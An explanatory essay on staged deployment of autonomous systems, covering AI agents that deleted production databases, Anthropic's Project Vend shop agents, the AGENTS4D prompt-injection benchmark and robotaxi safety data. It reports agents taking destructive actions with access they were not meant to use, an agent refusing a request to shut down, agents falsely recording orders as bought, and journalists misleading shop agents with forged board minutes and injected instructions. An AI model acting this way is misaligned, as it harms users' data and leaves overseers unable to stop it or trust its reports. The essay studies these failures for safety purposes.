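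Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting harm was much smaller than it first looked, mainly because the agent's request did not destroy those copies.

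### What the hosting company changed

Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its programming interface carried them out at once. The company had assumed that whoever wrote a program knew what it would do. Railway now applies the delay to both, and to backups.

Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete alone, such as a text message or an email to the owner. That would help, but an agent with access to its user's email could approve its own request. A delay works no matter who sent the request, if somebody notices the problem in time. People are likely to notice a missing database, but a few hundred wrong prices might go unnoticed for weeks.

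Railway also could not tell that an agent was making the request. The request carried a valid token, so the interface treated it like one from any automated script. Abdelwahab now recommends a separate access point for AI tools, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach. The tool gets short-lived credentials and a fixed list of actions. This identifies and limits agents that use the access point, but an agent that finds an old token on a disk can still bypass it, as the one at PocketOS did.

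A later case may have ended worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season of a Swedish series. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* adds that the premiere was on hold and that hundreds of days of work were reportedly lost. If so, the important difference from PocketOS was probably that there was no copy the agent couldn't reach.

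### Project Vend, from one office to three cities

Each database case began when a developer gave an agent too much access, often unknowingly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs deliberately put an agent in charge of a small shop and then let it deal with more people.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were all Anthropic staff in San Francisco. Claudius worked within tight limits. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler and did the physical work.

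Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to people who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Overnight from March 31 to April 1, it began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It did refuse requests for dangerous goods, so a test limited to such requests would have made it look ready.

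Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, and a person still had to approve purchases. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London because staff there had asked for them. The company joked about expanding abroad before the business could reliably make a profit. Using demand as the test for expansion was tolerable here because the shop existed to find faults and the most anyone could lose was some money and snacks.

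Results improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedural change that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared the same blind spots. That made the second agent a poor supervisor, just as Ariane 5's backup guidance unit could not save the rocket because it was identical to the main unit and failed in the same way.

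The agents also remained easy to mislead. They were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price when an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

### Seventy journalists and a forged board resolution

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders use the shop for the first time, in the Wall Street Journal newsroom. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes something close to a natural experiment in which only the users changed. Claudius followed its rules while a handful of colleagues had access. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, and within days it was giving almost everything away. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Claudius cut every price to zero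 after another reporter invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods.

The number of users alone could produce much of this effect. If each user has a 5% chance of finding an argument that makes the agent drop its prices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% with five users and 97% with 70. Since everyone pays the same prices, one success is enough for the shop to sell out at the lower prices.

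Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent, Claudius, started with $1,000 and could spend at most $80 per purchase on its own. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red after approving purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either a person allowed the purchase or the limit failed. The limit also did not cover prices, so an agent could stay within it and still give away all its stock.

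A week later, Anthropic replaced the agent with the newer model and added the chief executive. The new pair refused discounts for a while. Then the reporter with the Soviet story produced forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages had crowded out the agent's instructions. If so, a short test would not have revealed the problem, however many people took part. To Vima also quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham as saying this version had fewer safeguards than the models customers use.

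### A shop with real staff and a lease

Andon Labs then tested an agent in a shop open to the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, called Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop did not need. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, and that rent was around $7,500 a month. These are early figures, and many new shops lose money at first.

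| Stage | Who dealt with the agent | Main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Anthropic office, spring 2025 | Staff | No contact with real suppliers | Lost money |
| Offices in three cities, later in 2025 | Staff | A person approved purchases | Mostly profitable, but easy to mislead |
| Newsroom, November 2025 | Nearly 70 journalists | $80 per purchase without approval | More than $1,000 in the red |
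| San Francisco shop, 2026 | The public, applicants and employees | $100,000 budget | $2,000 in early sales against $15,000 of stock |

The lease makes Luna's budget a weaker limit on Andon Labs' possible losses. Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, almost three times what Luna had to spend. Andon Labs can switch the agent off immediately, but it will still owe the rent.

Employees are harder to protect than stock, because a bad schedule or an unfair dismissal affects someone's income. Andon Labs therefore employs the shop's two full-time workers itself and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This protects the people Luna hired but does less for the applicants it rejected, who wanted a job and had not set out to join an experiment.

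Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden, which passed a labour inspection. Lukas Petersson, the start-up's co-founder, thinks humans could hardly do better than the AI at running a vending machine, but finds shops and cafés messier. He benefits if people believe the claim about vending machines, so his admission about shops and cafés is perhaps more credible.

Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break one of Andon Labs' purchasing agents. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. That is better than accepting forged board minutes, but the newsroom's best attacker had needed over a hundred messages for her first success, so one refused letter doesn't show how this agent would handle such persistence. It had more trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders, recorded some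 items as bought when they were not, and left all the ordering until the night before the event.

The agent also refused when a journalist asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. The refusal may have been correct, since a shop that any customer could close by asking would be useless. But it means an operator needs a way to switch the agent off without its agreement.

### Tasks completed unsafely

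Attackers can use prompt injection to attack an agent without talking to it directly. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works on agents that handle office tasks.

They started with 76 ordinary tasks, each with a set of files and a document to produce. From these they made 328 cases, planting one attack in each case. The attack might be in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, the agent's stored memory, an add-on *skill* (a package of instructions and scripts), or an outside tool. They ran every case on 20 combinations of five models and four *harnesses* (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and the personal agent OpenClaw). A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of the 6,560 runs used a fresh container with fake passwords and data. Using criteria fixed in advance, they counted a run as unsafe if its records contained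 a forbidden action or an attempt at one.

Agents acted unsafely in 68.0% of the runs and completed the assigned task in 93.7%. Of the unsafe runs, 97% still produced the required document. Among completed runs, 70.6% were unsafe, slightly more than among all runs. Most people decide whether to trust an agent with more by judging its finished work, but in these runs finished work was no sign that the agent had acted safely.

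Results for one kind of attack did not carry over well to another. Zhou and colleagues calculated a second rate that leaves out safe runs in which the agent may never have come across the attack. By this measure, the agents acted unsafely 98.7% of the time when instructions were hidden in a skill, but 46.5% of the time when they were hidden in an outside tool. Rates also varied with the harness. Qwen3.7-Plus, the model with the lowest rates, ranged from 58.0% in OpenClaw to 63.9% in Codex. If a company changes either the model or the harness, the old system's record is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

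These rates are far above the 0–0.3% that Anthropic reported for its browser agent, but the tests have little in common. Zhou and colleagues tested no Claude models, added no defences of their own, and had a program answer the harnesses' permission requests, so no person could refuse them. They also ran each case only once per combination.

Every case contained an attack, so 68% isn't the risk in ordinary work either. As with the closed lanes, the overall rate depends on how often the agent meets the situation. If one real task in 1,000 contained an attack like these, the attacks would make agents act unsafely in about seven tasks per 10,000. If it were one in 100,000, the figure would be about seven per million. A benchmark can't show which estimate is closer, because it doesn't measure how common the attacks are in real use.

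### Incident lists without a denominator

Several organisations collect reports of harm. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152, and its *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS one, 40 weeks later, as incident 1469. The database covers AI of every kind, so these incident numbers do not measure the growth of agent failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security software company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.

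A list of reported incidents can grow while the rate of incidents per task falls, so a growing list does not prove that agents are becoming more dangerous. If a list gains 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of tasks that agents perform rises from 10 million to 100 million, reported incidents per million tasks fall from ten to two, and agents look five times safer.

But the share of incidents that get reported may also have changed. A deleted database was front-page technology news in 2025 and may soon be too ordinary to write about. If people reported one incident in four in the first year and one in twenty in the second, the true totals were 400 and 4,000. Both work out to 40 per million tasks, which would mean agents had not improved. The same list of reported incidents is consistent with agents getting better, staying the same or getting worse.

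The entries can also be wrong about severity. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated April 27, the day Crane announced the recovery, but records significant data loss. News reports come out when the damage looks worst, and summaries based on them can easily go uncorrected.

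Incident lists are still useful for learning how agents fail. The Replit and PocketOS cases led to specific repairs that could be justified without knowing how often such failures happen.

### What operators would have to count

SaaStr advises companies to start an agent with few permissions and add more as it proves reliable. This is sensible, but one company can rarely gather enough evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent deletes live data once in 10,000 sessions. A business that runs ten sessions a day, 250 days a year, would wait four years on average to see a deletion. By the rule of three, it would need 12 years without one to show that the rate was below one in 10,000, and it would have changed models dozens of times by then.

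Developers see millions of sessions and could pool the data. To help people decide what permissions to give agents, developers would have to report agents with access to live systems separately from those confined to a test copy, and approved actions separately from automatic ones. They would also need to name the model and harness and define an incident. A single total would mostly reflect harmless edits in project folders, much as Waymo's total mostly reflects its oldest cities. Developers would have to supplement the logs with user reports, because when an agent wrongly records an order as placed, the log shows no error.

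Hosting companies could provide a simpler measure. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could calculate the share of deletions that customers reverse. Customers have good reason to reverse a mistake, so the measure would not depend on anyone reporting it. If agents connected through a separate interface, Railway could compare their reversal rate with that of people using the website, which would give the field the human benchmark it lacks. However, the rate would cover only mistaken deletions. It would not include other mistakes, such as an agent giving away inventory or hiring someone at an illegal wage.

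## The cost of waiting, and the alternatives to staged confinement

Counting failures takes time, and a safer machine prevents no deaths until it is approved for use. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. If every car had been 80% less likely to kill, about 29,000 of those people would have lived, or roughly 80 a day.

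*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of driverless cars is that anything that slows automation harms the people who die in the meantime. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect the machines to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

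The argument can even extend to cars that are slightly worse than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that such cars would cause extra crashes at first, but that fewer people might die overall if early use helped developers improve them faster.

### RAND's forecast of the cost of delay

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for automated cars. One lets the public use them once they are 10% safer than the average driver, while the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

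| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. The two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Most of those deaths come later, since hardly anybody would own an automated car at the start and a delay also pushes back the years when the cars do most of the driving.

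Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved at least as many lives in the long run as waiting did, under every set of conditions that Kalra and Groves tried. In the worst case, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short run, early release did better under nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Kalra and Groves still recommended a middle ground, because people may not tolerate vehicles that are only slightly better than the average driver.

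These results depend on the inputs. The model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Users have to supply those figures, along with the growth in driving, the safety of ordinary cars and several others. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, the self-driving company. RAND says that he and his companies had no influence on the report.

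### The forecast nine years later

In the early scenario, consumers would buy self-driving cars in 2020. In December 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would sell its first few Cybercabs that month. These are two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals (Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026)).

Kalra and Groves found that waiting would do little harm if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. That judgement now looks doubtful. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million driverless miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo reached that level on less than a ten-thousandth of one year's traffic. Its cars drove on selected streets, and it cannot yet show a reduction in deaths, but it clearly learned a great deal from a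 small fleet.

However, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

The 10% threshold is also almost impossible to apply. Showing a death rate 10% below that of human drivers would take about 50 billion miles of driving, based on the method Kalra and Paddock used in 2016. So a regulator could not tell cars that were 10% better from cars that were 10% worse. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to check whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

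The study also compares early sale with late sale. Staged expansion differs from both, because a company that opens one district at a time releases its car early in that district and later in others. RAND's result is therefore a good argument against holding every car back until it is nearly perfect, but a weaker one against opening new domains in steps.

### Who bears the early harm

Total road deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. American traffic killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. Tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths, a little more than half of today's total for all road users. But about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year, many of them people who could not afford a robotaxi ride.

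Koopman argues that a better average safety record should be one of several requirements for autonomous cars. Another is that no identifiable group should face a substantially higher risk. A car could not make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another.

Human drivers also kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and keeping a safer car off the road leaves those pedestrians worse off. The objection is strongest when the risk to some group rises, but Waymo's figures so far show a lower risk for pedestrians. A car that is only 10% safer on average could much more easily raise the risk for some group.

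Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, wants to hold driverless cars to the standard of airlines, which have almost no passenger deaths in a typical year. Airlines took decades to reach that record, so it makes more sense as a target for driverless cars than as a condition for allowing them on the road.

A bad accident can also set the technology back. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. The dragging accident in San Francisco led to the end of Cruise. But Waymo drove nearly all of its driverless miles after that accident, so the damage fell mainly on the company responsible. Waymo had a better safety record, though, and the public might have had less reason to distinguish between companies if all of them had released cars that were barely better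 than human drivers.

Averages cause a further problem when a company enters a new domain. The listed inputs to RAND's model do not distinguish between cities or types of road, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 68% reduction for Waymo combines very different places. Carrier Management (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later injury figures there are good, but the overall figure was no evidence about Austin in particular. Koopman and Wagner therefore want the human rate used for comparison to come from the domain the car will enter, not from national statistics.

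### A year's head start in a new domain

Suppose a company could enter a new domain a year earlier and its cars would drive a billion miles there in that year. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would kill 11 people over that distance. If the cars are as safe in the new domain as they were in the old one, they would cause 80% fewer deaths and save 8.8 lives. If they are instead three times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill 33 people, 22 more than human drivers would have.

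With a probability q that the record fails to carry over, the expected number of lives saved is:

8.8 × (1 − q) − 22 × q

This is positive as long as q is below 29%. If the car is only 10% safer in the good case, it saves 1.1 lives there, and q has to be below about 5%. So the argument for deploying early is much stronger for a car that has already proved far safer elsewhere than for the barely better car in RAND's early scenario.

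The company's third choice is to drive at a tenth of the planned volume for three months, then go to full volume if the results are good and stop if they are bad. The table assumes that q is 20%.

| Choice | If the record carries over | If it does not | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expand fully at once | 8.8 saved | 22 lost | 2.6 saved |
| Start at a tenth for three months | 6.8 saved | 0.55 lost | 5.3 saved |

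The small start gives up two lives in the good case to avoid more than 21 deaths in the bad one, so it stops being worthwhile when q falls below about 8%. A company that can honestly defend a figure that low, perhaps because the new district is almost identical to the old one, should skip the pilot.

All this depends on recognising a bad car within 25 million miles. Deaths alone would not be enough, since a car three times as dangerous as a human driver has a 44% chance of killing nobody over that distance. Injury crashes would distinguish the bad car from the good one if they rose in the same proportion. Based on Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the bad car would have about 280 and the good one about 19. However, a shared fault that only a rare event triggers could easily stay hidden for three months.

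### Driving everywhere under supervision

Tesla instead sold a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can steer, change lanes and follow a route while the owner watches the road. Because owners buy the cars and act as safety drivers, the software runs in far more places than a test fleet could visit.

The weakness of this route is that the supervisor can miss the danger. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a similar task, waiting for something that rarely happens, and they rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

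Better software can make supervision harder. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100, so it crashes once every 100,000 miles. The next version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and catches nine out of ten, so it crashes just as often. The two versions have the same supervised record, although without a driver the first would crash every 1,000 miles and the second every 10,000.

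Crash reports confirm that supervisors miss obvious errors. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light and hit another vehicle, even though a driver was supposed to be watching.

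Reported crashes have since increased. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance engaged, four of them fatal. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes from January to September in which airbags inflated. Such crashes rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier.

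Owners also drove more miles with the system on, so more crashes do not necessarily mean a higher crash rate. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, and adds that even Tesla's own reports show fewer miles per collision. The share of miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. City streets are harder to drive, so part of any decline in miles per collision could come from this shift rather than from worse software.

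Outsiders cannot get much further, because the federal records on individual crashes are heavily redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found such redactions in the records of three deaths involving FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes another crash, in which a car crossed a highway median and killed a man. People in oncoming traffic cannot control how well a stranger supervises the system.

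It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the software caused a crash. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators found the driver had overridden the system. For more highly automated cars, Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, includes any crash in which the automation was on during the previous 30 seconds. That rule covers drivers who grab the wheel too late to help, but also drivers who take over safely and then make their own mistake.

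### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla limited where its cars could drive when it began removing the driver. Its robotaxi service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a human supervisor in each. According to Motorhead, Tesla began removing the supervisors on January 22, 2026. A small number of Cybercabs entered service in Austin on September 3, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls.

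By November, Tesla's robotaxis served eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where they still had drivers (Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). According to a crowd-sourced tracker, the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. Tesla draws a geofence in each city and enlarges it over time, much as Waymo does. Supervised driving elsewhere may have given the first stages a better start, but it did not let the company skip staged expansion.

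Starting with supervised driving may have saved Tesla time. The company announced in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes that it did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Waymo took ten years to drive as far, but it began with much older technology. Texas and Florida also put fewer obstacles in Tesla's way than California does, so the supervised miles cannot fully explain Tesla's speed.

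The safety record is limited. Motorhead counts 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes occurred over nearly 2 million miles to September, or about one per 80,000 miles, but crashes vary too much in severity for a simple comparison with human drivers. For example, the Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

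Tesla has moved some of its supervisors out of the car. Musk said in December that staff still move stuck cars remotely. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was steering, usually after the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. It found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote drivers take over when the software cannot handle a situation, so these crashes should count in the service's record even though the software was not driving.

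Rare situations may be as difficult for Tesla as for Waymo. NHTSA is considering a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones and offers three videos as evidence (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The agency listed no crashes.

Deploying a system everywhere under human supervision works better than expanding in stages when the supervisor has time to notice and undo errors, and when errors are common enough to keep the supervisor alert. Both are true for someone who checks an agent's draft letters before posting them. A driver at freeway speed doesn't have enough time to correct errors and, once the software is good, gets too little practice at catching them. For cars, supervised driving is more useful as a way to learn what a new region contains than as an alternative to staged expansion.

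### Metros, mines and separate lanes

Some autonomous machines never enter shared spaces. Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, and mining companies have run driverless haul trucks since the late 2000s. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep other people away from the machines, whatever the software does. Stopping is usually safe, so a simple braking monitor can catch many faults.

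Permanent separation removes most of the uncertainty about new domains, because the machines never move to one. Forty years of metro operation do not show how a driverless vehicle would handle a cyclist, but a metro operator does not need to know. The remaining risks come from people inside the boundary, such as passengers at the doors or mine workers in ordinary vehicles, and operators can train the workers.

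The barrier is the main cost. A tunnel costs about the same whether it carries one train an hour or thirty, so a metro needs many passengers to justify it. A mine owner already controls the land and sends trucks along the same few roads all day, which makes separation much cheaper.

Dedicated lanes for automated vehicles are a compromise that mainly burdens other drivers. If a city gives automated vehicles one lane of a three-lane road when they make up 5% of traffic, the other 95% has to fit into two lanes, each carrying about 43% more traffic than before. Traffic is spread evenly across the lanes only when a third of it is automated, and by then the vehicles presumably work well enough in ordinary lanes. They still share junctions with other traffic unless the city builds separate ramps.

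Permanent separation is the better choice where traffic is heavy, routes are fixed and strangers have no reason to be there. It is also better when one failure would do so much damage that even a small pilot in a shared space would be reckless. A separated system cannot replace taxis, because their passengers want to travel between ordinary streets.

### A separate market for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) applies the idea of separation to software agents that trade with one another. It classifies such markets by whether somebody designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily money and effects pass between the market and the human economy. A designer might want a nearly impermeable market so that a crash among agents does not reach people before anyone can react.

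For example, agents might trade computing time for credits, which their owners could exchange for at most $1 million a day in total. If a fault raised prices a hundredfold overnight, no more than $1 million could leave the market through the exchange before somebody investigated. The limit would restrict honest profits equally. Having no exchange would make the market safer still, but then its credits would buy nothing outside it.

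Controlled links of this kind are exposure caps. If the operator raises the limit as the market proves stable, this is staged expansion again and needs an expansion test. Calm trading under a low limit would be poor evidence that the market would stay stable under a much higher one, because the higher limit would attract more agents and give people more reason to manipulate them.

The proposal is untested. Tomasev and colleagues expect a permeable market to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it. A company whose agents trade directly for dollars avoids the limit and can offer its customers more, so each company has a reason to stay outside. Separation would therefore require banks or payment firms to refuse agents that bypass the market, which they can do only if they recognise those agents. Railway could not recognise the agent that used a valid token to delete PocketOS's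 data.
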